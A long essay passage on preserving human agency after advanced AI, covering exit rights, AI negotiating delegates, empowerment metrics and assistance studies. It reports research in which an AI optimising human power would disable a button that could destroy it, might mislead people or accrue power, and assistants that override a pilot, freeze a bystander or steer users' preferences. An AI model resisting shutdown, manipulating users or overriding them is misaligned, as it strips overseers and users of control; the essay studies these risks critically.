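Pluralist arrangements depend on exit rights, which the survey treats as the main safeguard against domination because they keep people from being trapped in a supposed utopia. But someone has to make communities honor those rights. In the Archipelago, anyone can walk into a UniGov embassy and get a free ticket out, and UniGov destroys any city that tries to stop them.

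UniGov has to be stronger than every community to do this, and it cannot let any community leave its jurisdiction, because the community's rulers could take unwilling members with them. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* notes that liberal countries already accept such an authority, the state. After advanced AI, however, such an authority might have to restrain groups and machines of vastly different abilities, and the survey finds that liberal pluralists have not explained what could restrain them.

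The authority may also have to do more than Nozick hoped. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* reports that the political theorist Chandran Kukathas denies that the framework is equivalent to a minimal state. UniGov does more than prevent invasions. For example, it teaches children and taxes people who benefit from a high-tax community's schools and then move away to avoid paying for them.

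This makes it risky for a group to give up its say in shared decisions in exchange for territory. The doctor's right to leave protects her from her own town, but she would need a say in how the enforcer works to be protected from it. If her town gave up all influence beyond its borders, it would have none over the one institution its freedom depends on. Even a group that cares only about personal control therefore has a practical reason to keep some say in shared decisions.

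Even a well-enforced right to leave may go unused. Alexander points out that Americans can move fairly easily between 50 states with different laws, and can often move to Canada, but hardly any do so for political reasons because they have homes, jobs, friends and families where they are. Abundance would remove the need to find a job and might make travel free, but people who moved would still leave their friends behind. So the fact that few people leave a community does not show that those who stay are happy there. As Bader observes, they may find moving too burdensome.

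To leave, the doctor would also need an income she could take with her and a community willing to admit her. If her income comes from her town, she would lose it by moving. UniGov's capital admits anyone, so she would always have at least one place to go.

Abundance would also make leaving a less effective form of pressure on communities. Slate Star Codex Abridged argues that oppressors would treat people better if all their workers could leave for a factory down the road. Nozick expected communities to compete for members by offering them roughly what their contributions were worth. Both arguments assume that communities need their members. A community whose machines did all the work could let its critics leave and lose only their companionship. The right to leave would still protect people who left, but it would do much less for those who stayed.

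### Children, and people who never want to leave

Nobody chooses the community they are born into. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick’s Utopia and the Problem of Children* raises the objection that parents in an isolated community might neglect their children's education, leaving the children unaware of other ways of life and unable to cope with them. Nozick agreed that children must somehow learn about the alternatives, but admitted that he had not worked out how.

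Alexander's answer is a compulsory class in which a UniGov representative tells children about the other communities, including the capital, and how to reach the nearest office that will help them leave. Children also learn that, with enough supporters, they can found a community of their own. UniGov also enforces strict laws on how parents may raise children, because an abused child may be too frightened or too loyal to ask for help.

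The class gives children more personal control by giving their parents less. It could also change the community, because children who learn that machines elsewhere could do all the village's work may see their chores differently. Nardo would keep such knowledge out of the inner shells of *Stratified Utopia* for that reason. But the children have the better claim because, unlike their parents, they did not choose the village. A compromise that respects this claim cannot guarantee that any community will survive into the next generation.

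Adults can also come to want whatever their community wants them to. According to Bader, Nozick's framework counts a community as a utopia if its members would rather be there than anywhere else, however they came to feel that way. A ruler could therefore meet the standard by brainwashing everyone who was unhappy, much as the gods in Taylor's story made Sisyphus love his stone. According to the survey, someone could also build digital minds that never want to leave, however bad their lives are.

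To prevent communities from making dissent impossible, the enforcer of a compromise would need rules about what kinds of mind people may create and what kinds of persuasion they may use. It would also have to distinguish teaching a community's values from making dissent impossible, a question that already causes disputes over religious schooling. A better test than counting departures might be to let people live elsewhere for a year, with their homes kept for them, and see whether they come back, though this would not help a mind built to refuse to go.

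### What could undo a settlement

One danger is that a group might demand concessions by threatening to do something another group would find terrible. Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise* warns that carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of the value that trade had created. People with better values may also be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to people who do. The essay leaves open whether groups could agree on a stable legal system that reliably prevented such threats.

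A settlement could also fail even if nobody makes threats or breaks the rules. Suppose two communities start with equal wealth. One hands nearly all its decisions to AI and grows by 5% a year, while the other keeps people in charge and grows by 2%. After a century the first is about 18 times as rich, and the second's share of their combined wealth has fallen from 50% to about 5%. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same pressure among companies and governments.

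Space could make the gap much larger. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) points out that the sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. A country or company that claimed the solar system's resources early could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one and dominate the others without attacking them.

Whether the slower community should mind its neighbours' wealth depends on what its members want. If they want only a secure region and the freedom to live as they please, that wealth does them no harm as long as the enforcer protects them. If they also want a say in the common rules, they lose it whenever influence follows wealth. The groups could prevent this by fixing each community's votes on those rules in advance, as some federations do for their smaller states. The richer community might then try to buy votes or change how they are allocated.

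Competition could also reduce diversity because some ideas spread more easily than others and some communities have more children than others. The survey argues that liberal pluralists should not object if everyone freely comes to prefer the same way of life, but should object if people give up their own way only to keep pace. These reasons are hard to tell apart. A young mathematician who leaves a village without AI may prefer life outside, or she may be leaving because all her friends have gone.

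A settlement designed to resist such changes could become too rigid. To protect exit rights permanently, people would have to make the framework very hard to alter, which would give later generations less say. The survey compares this to a constitution, which people can amend only with broad agreement, but notes that a rule can be so hard to change that it is effectively permanent.

Forethought suggests that major laws and institutions should expire, perhaps after 20 years, unless people vote to renew them. Thomas Jefferson proposed 19 years, arguing that "the earth belongs always to the living generation". Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Its members started negotiating permanent terms after five years, and these came into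 force four years later.

Expiry dates are less attractive to a weak group. If B became 999 times richer than A under the first agreement, A would not want to renegotiate its right to exist every 20 years. A might do better if its home region and its members' right to leave had protections that were very hard to change, and only the division of distant resources was temporary. Forethought also suggests delaying large-scale settlement of space, which would suit people who want a shared say because the decisions they hope to influence would still be open.

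### Bargains struck by AI

People might leave these negotiations to the superintelligent delegates that Forethought expects. If those delegates decided how people would share the future, people might lose their say in the process meant to protect their agency.

People can use a delegate and still have a say. Someone who hires a lawyer to negotiate a divorce still has personal control if she sets the aims, understands the main terms and can refuse to sign. Voters likewise have a shared say through representatives they can dismiss. People would lose their say if the delegates' reasoning were so complicated that approval became a formality, or if refusing left them so badly off that they had no real choice. Whether or not they kept their say, they would lose some efficacy by delegating, because negotiating with other groups is one of the few tasks that might still have needed people.

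A delegate can also misjudge how much people want to be involved. Suppose A's delegate puts w at 0.4 when the true figure is 0.9. The delegate calculates that full separation would raise A's score from 0.5 to 0.6, so it agrees, but the score actually falls to 0.1. A's members may not notice the mistake for years, because they have their region and live as they like. Few people know in advance how much they would miss having a say in decisions they had always shared.

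The delegate could also make its estimate come true by changing what A's members want. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* warns that it is hard to tell an AI that represents someone's preferences from one that subtly shapes them. An assistant that talked to A's members every day could gradually persuade them that distant galaxies were none of their concern. They would then be satisfied with the deal, much as a brainwashed community is satisfied with its ruler. Giving everyone a separate delegate would not solve the problem if all the delegates came from the same few companies. The survey adds that personal delegates, each serving one person's present values, could not catch a moral mistake that everyone was making.

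People could let AI draft the terms but make the main decisions themselves, especially how much influence to give up and whether they could take it back. They could also try separation for 20 years before making it permanent, while keeping independent advisers and enough power to refuse renewal. By then A's members would know from experience whether they missed having a say, but B would have had 20 years to grow richer.

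## How agency is measured and made a goal for AI

An AI delegate can serve people badly by misjudging or changing what they want. Some researchers hope to avoid both problems by building AI that increases people's ability to influence what happens, whatever they turn out to want. To train such a system, they need a computable measure of that ability.

### Empowerment

In 2005, the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure that they called empowerment:

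empowerment = max I(a₁, …, aₙ ; sₙ)

Here a₁ to aₙ are a person's next n actions, and sₙ is the state of the world after them. I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much someone would learn about that state from knowing her actions. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions. Empowerment therefore depends on what she could do rather than what she does, and *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes it as a matter of possibility rather than actual reward.

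If nothing happens by chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states a person can reach. Suppose she stands on a grid and at each step can move one cell north, south, east or west, or stay put. In two steps she has 25 possible sequences of moves, but many end in the same cell. For example, going east and then west leaves her where she started, as does staying put twice.

| Where she starts | Cells she can reach in two steps | Empowerment |
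|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Beside a wall | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| In a corner | 6 | 2.58 bits |

Each extra bit doubles the number of outcomes she can choose between, and chance reduces the number of bits. A light switch that always works gives her 1 bit, one that does the opposite of what she wants one time in ten gives her 0.53 bits, and one that works at random gives her 0 bits. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) explains that the original version of the measure counts only influence she can later perceive.

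People seem to dislike having little empowerment. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) links the idea to the psychologist Martin Seligman's work on learned helplessness, which holds that being stuck in a situation where your actions have random effects, or none, can damage mental health. It also cites a study in which people found a task frustrating when they had little empowerment and performed better when they had more.

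The measure captures part of what the doctor lost when her patients switched to an AI. If a patient will recover with her treatment and die without it, her decision determines which happens, so she has 1 bit of influence over the outcome. If an AI will cure him whatever she does, she has 0 bits. But the outcome she can no longer cause is his death, which she never wanted.

Empowerment also measures efficacy without measuring how much the outcome matters. A free choice among 1,024 holiday destinations is worth 10 bits, so an AI could raise the doctor's score by taking over her patient and offering her the holidays. Her vote in a national election would add almost nothing to her score, because one vote hardly ever changes the result. Empowerment is therefore closest to personal control, and it barely measures a shared say in decisions.

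### Helping someone without knowing what she wants

To increase another person's empowerment, an assistant estimates how many outcomes she could bring about after each action it might take. Suppose she is in the corner of the grid, with boxes in both cells next to her. She can't move, so her empowerment is 0 bits. If the assistant removes one box, she can reach 4 cells in two steps, which is 2 bits. If it removes both, she can reach 6, which is 2.58 bits. The assistant therefore removes both boxes without knowing which cell she wants to reach.

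*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes what the researchers believed was the first assistant of this kind to help real users. It cleared a path for people and left them to reach the goal themselves. An assistant that knew the goal did better, but one that had to guess the goal could get it wrong and get in the way.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) used effective empowerment, a version of empowerment that is easier to calculate. It is based on how the person actually chooses actions rather than the best possible way to choose them. The researchers also warned that anyone could reverse a sign in the program and get an assistant that minimises a person's empowerment.

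*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. Such assistants often write a long block based on a wrong assumption, and the programmer then has to find and fix the mistake. Ellis and colleagues reasoned that when she writes something predictable, her typing has little influence on how the program turns out, so the assistant should write those parts and stop when she has a real decision to make.

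To find the stopping points, they took 4,138 programming problems with attempted solutions and had a language model estimate how likely each stretch of code was. They then trained the assistant to suggest the longest stretch whose probability stayed above a threshold. In the main simulations, the threshold was about 80% and another language model played the programmer. The simulated programmer's success rate on difficult problems was 192% higher on average than with an assistant trained to copy a set amount of code.

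Eighteen people then tried two assistants without knowing which was which, and 78% preferred the one trained for empowerment. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the other assistant, and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other assistant's, and later deleted less of what they accepted.

People evidently liked an assistant that interrupted less, but the study cannot show that they liked it because it left the decisions to them. The other assistant had no special training and wrote more. The method also depends on how much of the code a language model can predict. A better model could predict more, so under the same rule it would leave the programmer less to write.

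### Whether empowerment is almost all people need

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, the blogger Jacob Cannell makes the much bolder claim that an AI could help people with whatever they will want in a thousand years, including things they cannot imagine now, by keeping them alive and making them healthy, rich and well informed. These advantages make almost any long-term goal easier to reach, so the AI would not need a detailed list of people's values, which might contain mistakes that became permanent. Cannell thinks the values that differ most from empowerment are also the ones people are most likely to outgrow. He compares his proposal to the golden rule, since the AI would do for a person what it would want done for itself if it were in that person's place and thinking far ahead.

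Cannell's argument is strongest when people don't yet know what they will want. Good parents, for example, keep a child healthy and teach her to read without choosing her career. The argument is weaker for adults who already care about particular things.

*My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* objects that human drives only roughly track empowerment. Fear of heights helps people avoid falls, and a quick temper may stop others from taking advantage, but people don't get angry in order to keep their options open. This rough match tends to fail in unfamiliar conditions, and abundance would be unfamiliar. People may want status because respect once brought allies and food, but they could go on wanting respect when they needed neither.

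Cannell replies that children learn to seek status early on, when they discover how much depends on what their parents think. He may be right about where the wish comes from, but its origin does not determine what an adult wants now. If a woman sings in a choir because she wants to sing, but an evening course would leave her with more options, an AI whose only goal was to empower her would favor the course.

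Many options are also worth having only because people can eventually act on them, which often means giving up others. A couple who spend their savings on a house and have a child have closed off most of the other lives they could have led. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* describes this tradeoff as perhaps the main risk of the approach, since pursuing one goal often makes a person less able to pursue others. In one of the *AvE* experiments, an assistant helped people land a simulated spacecraft. When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the assistant tended to override the pilot and hover, because a craft in the air has more places it can go than one that has landed.

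Cannell describes another early experiment, by Franzmeyer and colleagues, in which an assistant opened a door for its partner and moved aside so that the partner could enter a narrow tunnel with a reward at the end. When the assistant could plan only a few steps ahead, it blocked the tunnel because its partner would have had fewer places to go once inside.

Planning further ahead solves the problem in the tunnel, where the narrow part is short. Cannell also accepts that empowerment conflicts with short-term pleasures, and suggests that AI could learn about those separately. But some commitments narrow a person's options for the rest of her life, and marriage partly consists in giving up alternatives. The conflict is worst at the end of life because, as Cannell observes, dying people have almost no empowerment. If an old woman decided to stop medical treatment, his AI would have a reason to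 oppose her, taking away her personal control to raise her empowerment score.

### When helping one person disempowers another

Cannell's AI could be built to empower one person or everybody, and the difference matters because people get in one another's way. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested how helping one person affects a bystander, by simulating a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes on a grid of 25 cells. They trained assistants either to maximise the user's effective empowerment or to infer her goal and help her reach it. They then compared the bystander's effective empowerment with what he had when the assistant acted at random.

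They used 400 random layouts, 100 for each level of ability. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander ended up with less empowerment.

| What the assistant could do | Trained to maximise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

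The assistant harmed the bystander in several ways. In one layout, it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. In another, the bystander started out shut in a corner, and the assistant left him there because the user never needed to go there. When the assistant could freeze him for three steps, it did so repeatedly if he tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that the assistant trained to infer goals treated his movements as interference. The one trained for empowerment modelled his movements as random, so it had less reason to stop him.

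Greater ability did not always make things worse, but it made the choice of goal matter more. The two goals gave similar results with the weakest assistant and very different results with the strongest. These figures measure how often the bystander lost empowerment, not how much. The simulated bystander also never changed his behaviour in response, though a person would.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues trained the assistant to maximise the user's and the bystander's empowerment together, with equal weight. In 106 layouts where an assistant that cared only about the user had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased his empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached her goals significantly less often. Somebody therefore has to decide how to weigh one person's options against another's, and equal weighting is only one possibility.

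### Counting the goals that people could reach

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) work out such weights for a whole population and replace empowerment with a measure based on goals.

One problem with empowerment as a measure is that influence is useless to someone who cannot get what she wants with it. Suppose a lift serves eight floors and every button is wired to the wrong one. Each button still leads to a different floor, so passengers have 3 bits of empowerment, but those who trust the labels never arrive where they meant to go. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that being able to reach many different goals guarantees a certain amount of empowerment, but that empowerment does not guarantee any ability to reach goals.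 In the paper's simulations, the two kinds of measure agreed on which situation was best only about half the time.

The other reason is that people make mistakes and don't know everything. Cannell gives the example of somebody at a computer, where some sequence of keystrokes would give her control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. On a naive measure the money is already hers, even though she has no chance of finding the sequence.

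Heitzig and Potham define a person's power as

I = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + …)

where each C is the probability that she would reach a particular goal if she tried, with a discount for delay. The AI considers a wide range of possible goals and does not guess which one she has. It does need a model of how people behave, including the mistakes they make. Squaring the probabilities favours reliability. Someone who can be sure of reaching either of two goals has 1 bit, while someone with a 50% chance of reaching any of four has none.

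On this measure, an AI would limit how many options it offers people, because longer menus lead to more wrong choices. For one plausible level of human error, Heitzig and Potham's formula gives a best menu of about 19 options. But their model of error also implies that someone offered 19 options would pick the one she meant only 53% of the time, which is a strange ideal for a helpful assistant. If designers replaced the square in the formula with the tenth power, the best menu would have two options and she would choose correctly 95% of the time. How much choice people got would thus depend heavily on the exponent, which Heitzig and Potham chose for its convenient formal properties.

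Their treatment of mistaken orders is more appealing. If someone gives the wrong order one time in ten, the AI would ask her once to confirm her order. In their example, this raises her chance of getting what she wanted from 89% to 96%, with both figures slightly discounted for delay.

To combine different people's power, they use a formula that gives most weight to those who have least. In its simplest form the total is

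P = −log₂(2^(−I₁) + 2^(−I₂) + …)

| First person's power | Second person's power | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0 bits | 1 bit | −0.58 |
| 0 bits | 10 bits | −0.001 |
| 2 bits | 2 bits | 1 |

If the first person loses his last choice between two things, the total falls below zero no matter how powerful the second becomes. So an AI with this goal would have no reason to take away one person's last choice to benefit a single other person who already had at least 1 bit, though it could have a reason if the other person had no choices. The protection weakens with more people. If three people had 1 bit each, large enough gains for two of them would outweigh the loss of the third person's last choice.

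Designers can strengthen the protection by multiplying every I in the formula by a number greater than 1. To protect one person's last choice against gains for a million others who each started with 1 bit, that number would have to be about 20. Heitzig and Potham set it to 1 in an earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). Whoever sets the number decides how many people must gain before the AI may leave somebody with no choices.

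In a small experiment in that earlier version, a simulated person could not get through a locked door, and the robot did not know where she wanted to go. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way.

Heitzig and Potham also analysed what would happen if a person had one button to pause the AI and another to destroy it. In most cases the AI would leave the pause button working but disable the other, because destroying the AI would permanently deprive the person of its help. The more people depended on such an AI, the stronger its reason would be to stop them from getting rid of it. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that it might also mislead people about one another's behaviour if that helped them to cooperate, or gain more power for itself than it gave to them. They call for independent experts to look for flaws before anyone relies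 on it.

Their total depends only on what each individual can do. A population could score well if everyone had a wide choice of homes, hobbies and friends but nobody could change a law. In a footnote, they suggest the AI could also count goals that groups could reach together. This would come closer to measuring people's shared say in decisions, though someone would have to decide which groups to include.

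### How AI could shape what people intend

All these measures concern whether people can get what they want, and don't show where the wants came from. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that an AI could follow people's intentions faithfully, never lie or use force, and still leave them with less agency.

The argument starts from the fact that people's intentions depend partly on their surroundings, which will increasingly include AI. A system that succeeds by satisfying people's intentions can do better if those intentions become simpler and easier to satisfy. It may therefore come to narrow what people want, even if it does not seek power. People might not notice, since psychologists have found that someone can feel in control of an action she did not cause.

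Mitelut and colleagues ran simple simulations in which artificial learners chose between options on an AI's recommendation. Small chance biases grew over time. The AI could also change the learners' goals drastically, even when its influence on their values was 10 to 100 times weaker than other influences. One remedy they suggest is a fixed limit on how much AI may influence people's values. They also want AI developers to treat agency as a separate goal, instead of assuming that a system that does what people intend will protect their agency.

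The measures described earlier handle this problem poorly. Suppose a woman is equally likely to spend her evening singing, painting, gardening or playing chess. After a year of an AI's recommendations, she sings on 97% of evenings and does each of the others on 1%. Her empowerment is still 2 bits because she can still do any of the four. Her effective empowerment has fallen from 2 bits to 0.24, but it would have fallen just as far if she had discovered on her own that she loved singing. To tell the two cases apart, we would need to know what caused the change.

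Mitelut and colleagues' simulations show that such narrowing can happen, but not how strong it would be among people who have friends, books and habits of their own. The researchers also suggest a test that counts an AI as pre-empting human agency once it can predict people's future choices well enough, perhaps more than 30% of the time. This threshold seems far too low. A husband may know what his wife will order at every restaurant without reducing her agency, though using such predictions to steer her would threaten it.

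Mitelut and colleagues think AI systems would increasingly have to judge what preserves human agency, because people could not foresee all the effects of a very capable AI. If so, people would depend on AI to assess how much agency they had, and might have no good way to check its assessments.

### What current assistants do

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how 25 language models respond when a user's agency is at stake. One language model wrote 500 short messages for each of six situations, and another graded the 25 models' replies using a list of faults.

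| What the assistant should do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Respect a user's unusual values instead of steering her towards conventional ones | 42.1% |
| Correct a false statement that the user made in passing | 39.6% |
| Leave a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Help a student to work out an answer without giving it away | 33.5% |
| Decline to become a user's partner or take on a similar role | 33.0% |
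| Ask for missing information before answering | 24.2% |

Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at respecting unusual values, scoring 25.1%. Newer models were not always better. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% for turning down relationships with users, while its Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. The newest models in the study were from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the assistants people use today. They still suggest that support for agency will not improve just because models become more capable.

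A high score may also not always be good for the user. If the doctor has thought for months about retiring and asks an AI to decide for her, a refusal keeps the decision hers but overrides her choice to hand it over. Sturgeon and colleagues expect people to disagree about such cases and advise developers not to treat the scores as targets. The 468 people who marked some of the replies often disagreed with each other. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a typical person's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32, while the AI marker's agreement with the human average was 0.58.

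In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to examine 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Real conversations can show how often people lose control to an assistant, which tests with invented users cannot. The study calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Unlike Klyubin's measure, this definition takes account of beliefs and values, so a prisoner who sees his situation clearly and acts on his own values is empowered, however few options he has.

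Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude risked seriously distorting someone's view of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1% of those about software.

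Some people asked Claude to write romantic messages for them over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Claude supplied the exact wording and emojis, and told them, for example, to wait three or four hours before replying. They seemed to send the messages almost unchanged. Sharma and colleagues found clear signs in 0.018% of all conversations that the person had acted against their own values. The true figure is probably higher, because few people return to a chatbot to say they regret taking its advice.

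In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the models had changed or because different people had started giving ratings. Users approved of the risky conversations more often than of others. Developers who train models to win approval could therefore unintentionally make the problem worse, although some users may want to let an AI decide.

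A woman who has an AI write all her messages to her boyfriend is using her personal control to give some of it up, and she may be pleased with the result at the time. A few people in the study later wrote of such messages that "it wasn't me". A rating at the end of the conversation would not have shown this later change of mind.

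## What life would be like if AI or institutions put agency first

People who wanted to protect agency could build AI that enlarges what each person can do, or they could limit AI so that some tasks and decisions stay with people. Under the first design, the doctor could have almost anything except patients who needed her. Limiting AI might let her keep her patients, but some of them would die of illnesses that a machine could have cured.

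### An AI that grants wishes until they collide

*Optimizing for Agency?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical superintelligence whose only goal is agency. Every person and animal is surrounded by a domain where the AI does what they want, and each domain extends until it meets another. If a man is hungry, a drone brings him a burrito. If a woman walking across a field decides there should be a house there, robots start building one.

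Suppose her neighbour wants the field left alone. The AI isn't allowed to manipulate either of them, because that would reduce their agency, so it has them negotiate. They might agree to put the house somewhere else, or to build it in the field and give him some of the land. According to the post, both would still have maximum agency.

That is plausible if she only wanted a good view, since another hill would do. But if her grandparents farmed this field and he has walked in it every morning for forty years, at least one of them must give up something that no other land can replace. The terms also depend on what the AI would do if the talks failed. If it left the field alone until both agreed, he could veto the house. If it built the house unless both agreed otherwise, he would have to offer her something to give it up. So the AI would need rules about who owns what before it could tell where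 one person's domain ends and the other's begins, and the goal of maximising agency does not supply those rules.

The chance of a veto would also grow with the number of people who could object. If 100 people could object to the house and each had a 1% chance of doing so, there would be a 37% chance that nobody would object and she could build it. With 500 people, the chance would be 0.7%.

The post suggests training the AI on simulated people, whose options it would try to increase without reducing anyone else's. An AI that counted options would undervalue anybody who mainly wanted things to stay as they were. If a woman wants to build a house and her neighbour wants nothing built, counting options tends to favour her, because the house gives her many new things to do and leaving things alone gives him no new options.

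### Sleep, death and addiction

In this world nobody could kill or injure anyone without their consent, so people and fish would be practically immortal. The post also raises the concern that people might not be able to sleep or die, because they can't act while asleep or dead. But keeping someone awake also takes away a choice, so the post expresses the hope that people could voluntarily give up some or all of their agency.

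An AI that planned a few days ahead would let a woman sleep, because she can do more when she is rested. Death is a harder problem, because an AI that added up choices would refuse it, just as Cannell's AI would have a reason to keep the old woman in treatment. To respect a decision to die, designers would have to treat people's control over their own lives as a right that the AI may not trade away for a higher total of choices.

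Immortality would also make people's domains conflict more often. If nobody died and the population grew by 1% a year, there would be about 21,000 times as many people after a thousand years. A couple who had a child would leave everyone else with slightly less room.

The post calls for people to be free of addictive stimuli. People could ask the AI to "brainwash" them out of an addiction, and the AI could also step in when it judged that someone had lost their agency. Treatment that people choose for themselves clearly gives them more control. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in tying autonomy to second-order desires, or what people want to want. A gambler who hates gambling has a second-order desire to lose the urge, and the AI would be helping him act on it.

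A gambler who is happy with his life is harder to deal with. An AI with the authority to cure him against his will would need a way to tell him from a violinist who practises ten hours a day and neglects her friends. One option is to let the AI act only on instructions people had given in advance, as a drinker might tell his wife to hide the car keys. That rule would protect the violinist, but it would leave some addicts untreated.

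### A world of one's own

The AI could prevent people's wishes from conflicting by giving everybody a separate world. According to the post, people might all end up in simulations, where the AI could control every detail, and ideally they would be free to leave and come back. The woman would get her house and her neighbour would get a field. But he wanted the real field left alone, so a perfect copy would not console him if he knew robots were digging up the original.

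She would also need company, and she would be alone unless the other people in her simulation were conscious. But conscious people would have domains of their own, so the collisions would return. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay *Amputation of Destiny* suggests filling such worlds with real digital people who care little about status. They would see her as a hero and be glad of the adventure, even after learning that their memories were invented. The AI would then have put conscious people in danger so that she could rescue them. Their approval would be weak evidence that this was acceptable, because the AI had designed them to approve.

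The post warns that people in such a future could become extremely self-centred and lose some of the meaning they find in humanity. This seems likely, because nobody would need a neighbour to cook a meal, lend a ladder or look after the cat. The quarrel over the field might be one of the few times two people still needed something from each other. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) describes a related worry that excellent AI will make people passive, like bystanders who assume somebody else will help.

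### The house she did not build

The house is in the field only because the woman freely chose to have it there, but she put no effort into making it. It may be a very good house, but she can't take much credit for it. She could have asked for bricks instead and spent three years building the house herself, which would have made it her achievement, in the way that finishing a difficult game is.

Being useful to other people is much harder to get by asking the AI for it. The doctor could ask for a clinic and have it by evening, but she couldn't get patients this way, because they could ask the AI for a better cure. The more options it gives other people, the less reason they have to need her. This kind of AI could therefore increase everyone's personal control while reducing their efficacy.

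### Help that leaves something to do

Designers could try to make people's efficacy part of the AI's goal, but this would be hard to get right. Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* gives an example. An AI whose goal is for a man to have at least $1 million predicts that he will earn $999,750 by his own work, so it gives him the other $250. He might say that he earned 99.975% of the money himself. But he would have had $1 million even if he had done nothing, because the AI would have given him all of it.

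| What the AI does | He ends up with, if he works | He ends up with, if he does nothing | Difference his work makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tops him up to $1 million | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Gives him $250 and leaves | $1,000,000 | $250 | $999,750 |
| Gives him $1 million and leaves | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |

The gift in the last row is 4,000 times as large as the one above it, and his work still counts in full. Governments face a similar choice. If everyone receives a basic income, each dollar a person earns is an extra dollar before tax. If the state tops people up to a guaranteed minimum, someone who earns less than the minimum gains nothing by working.

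An AI that cared about people's efficacy would decide in advance how much to help them and go no further. *Free to Optimize* suggests that the best thing it could give people might be a world with better rules, stable and simple enough to plan around. Nobody prays to gravity to spare their aeroplane, because people know that gravity works the same way for everyone. A commenter replied that the rules people would most want might be so complicated that only an intelligence could run them. For example, a rule that no child ever drowns would require something to watch every pond.

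In medicine, this sort of help might mean supplying vaccines and good instruments and leaving the rest to the doctor. Suppose she cures 90 of every 100 seriously ill patients and a machine would cure 99. If the machine is not used, nine more patients die. If it treats the patients she fails to cure, those nine live, but her patients then recover whether or not she is a good doctor. Yudkowsky makes an exception for such cases, writing that he would not care whether he or the AI cured cancer as long as somebody did. This seems right, but the exception covers most of what made the doctor's work important.

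The AI could hide its safety net by telling the doctor that nobody would help, then secretly saving the patients she failed. *Free to Optimize* doubts that people would believe it, since the American central bankers Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke had little success with the same approach. A superintelligence might lie more convincingly. But people want to steer their own lives, and falsely believing that they do is not enough. The deceived doctor would have lost her efficacy without knowing it. She would also have lost some personal control, since she would be giving up her evenings and weekends because of a lie.

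Honest make-work has a different weakness. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, superintelligent Minds run a rich and peaceful society, and some of its human citizens go on missions to help less advanced civilisations. *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* calls this service a sham, because the Minds could make avatars that do the job better than any human. *Amputation of Destiny* likewise rejects giving people meaning by handing them "cute little roles". It also points out that rescuing victims cannot give life a lasting purpose, because one day there will be no more victims.

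An AI that openly refused to help would not deceive anyone, but it could be paternalistic. *Local Ordinances of Fun* reproduces a conversation in which one speaker finds the idea of living by one's own strength unappealing and objects to enforcing it, but has no wish to stop others from living that way. Letting people decide how much help they receive would meet this objection when only their own projects are at stake, such as when a woman wants to build her house without the AI. But a doctor could not reasonably keep the AI away from her patients.

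### The case against building superhuman agents

Some people who prize autonomy think nobody should build superhuman agents, even ones that do exactly what people intend. One of them argued in 2022 that such agents would put invention, discovery and many kinds of self-fulfilment permanently out of human reach. On this view, discoveries made by other minds on humanity's behalf would not make up for the loss, because it matters that people make them themselves. The proposed alternative was AI with superhuman intelligence but no aims of its own, which would strengthen human thinking and leave the decisions to people.

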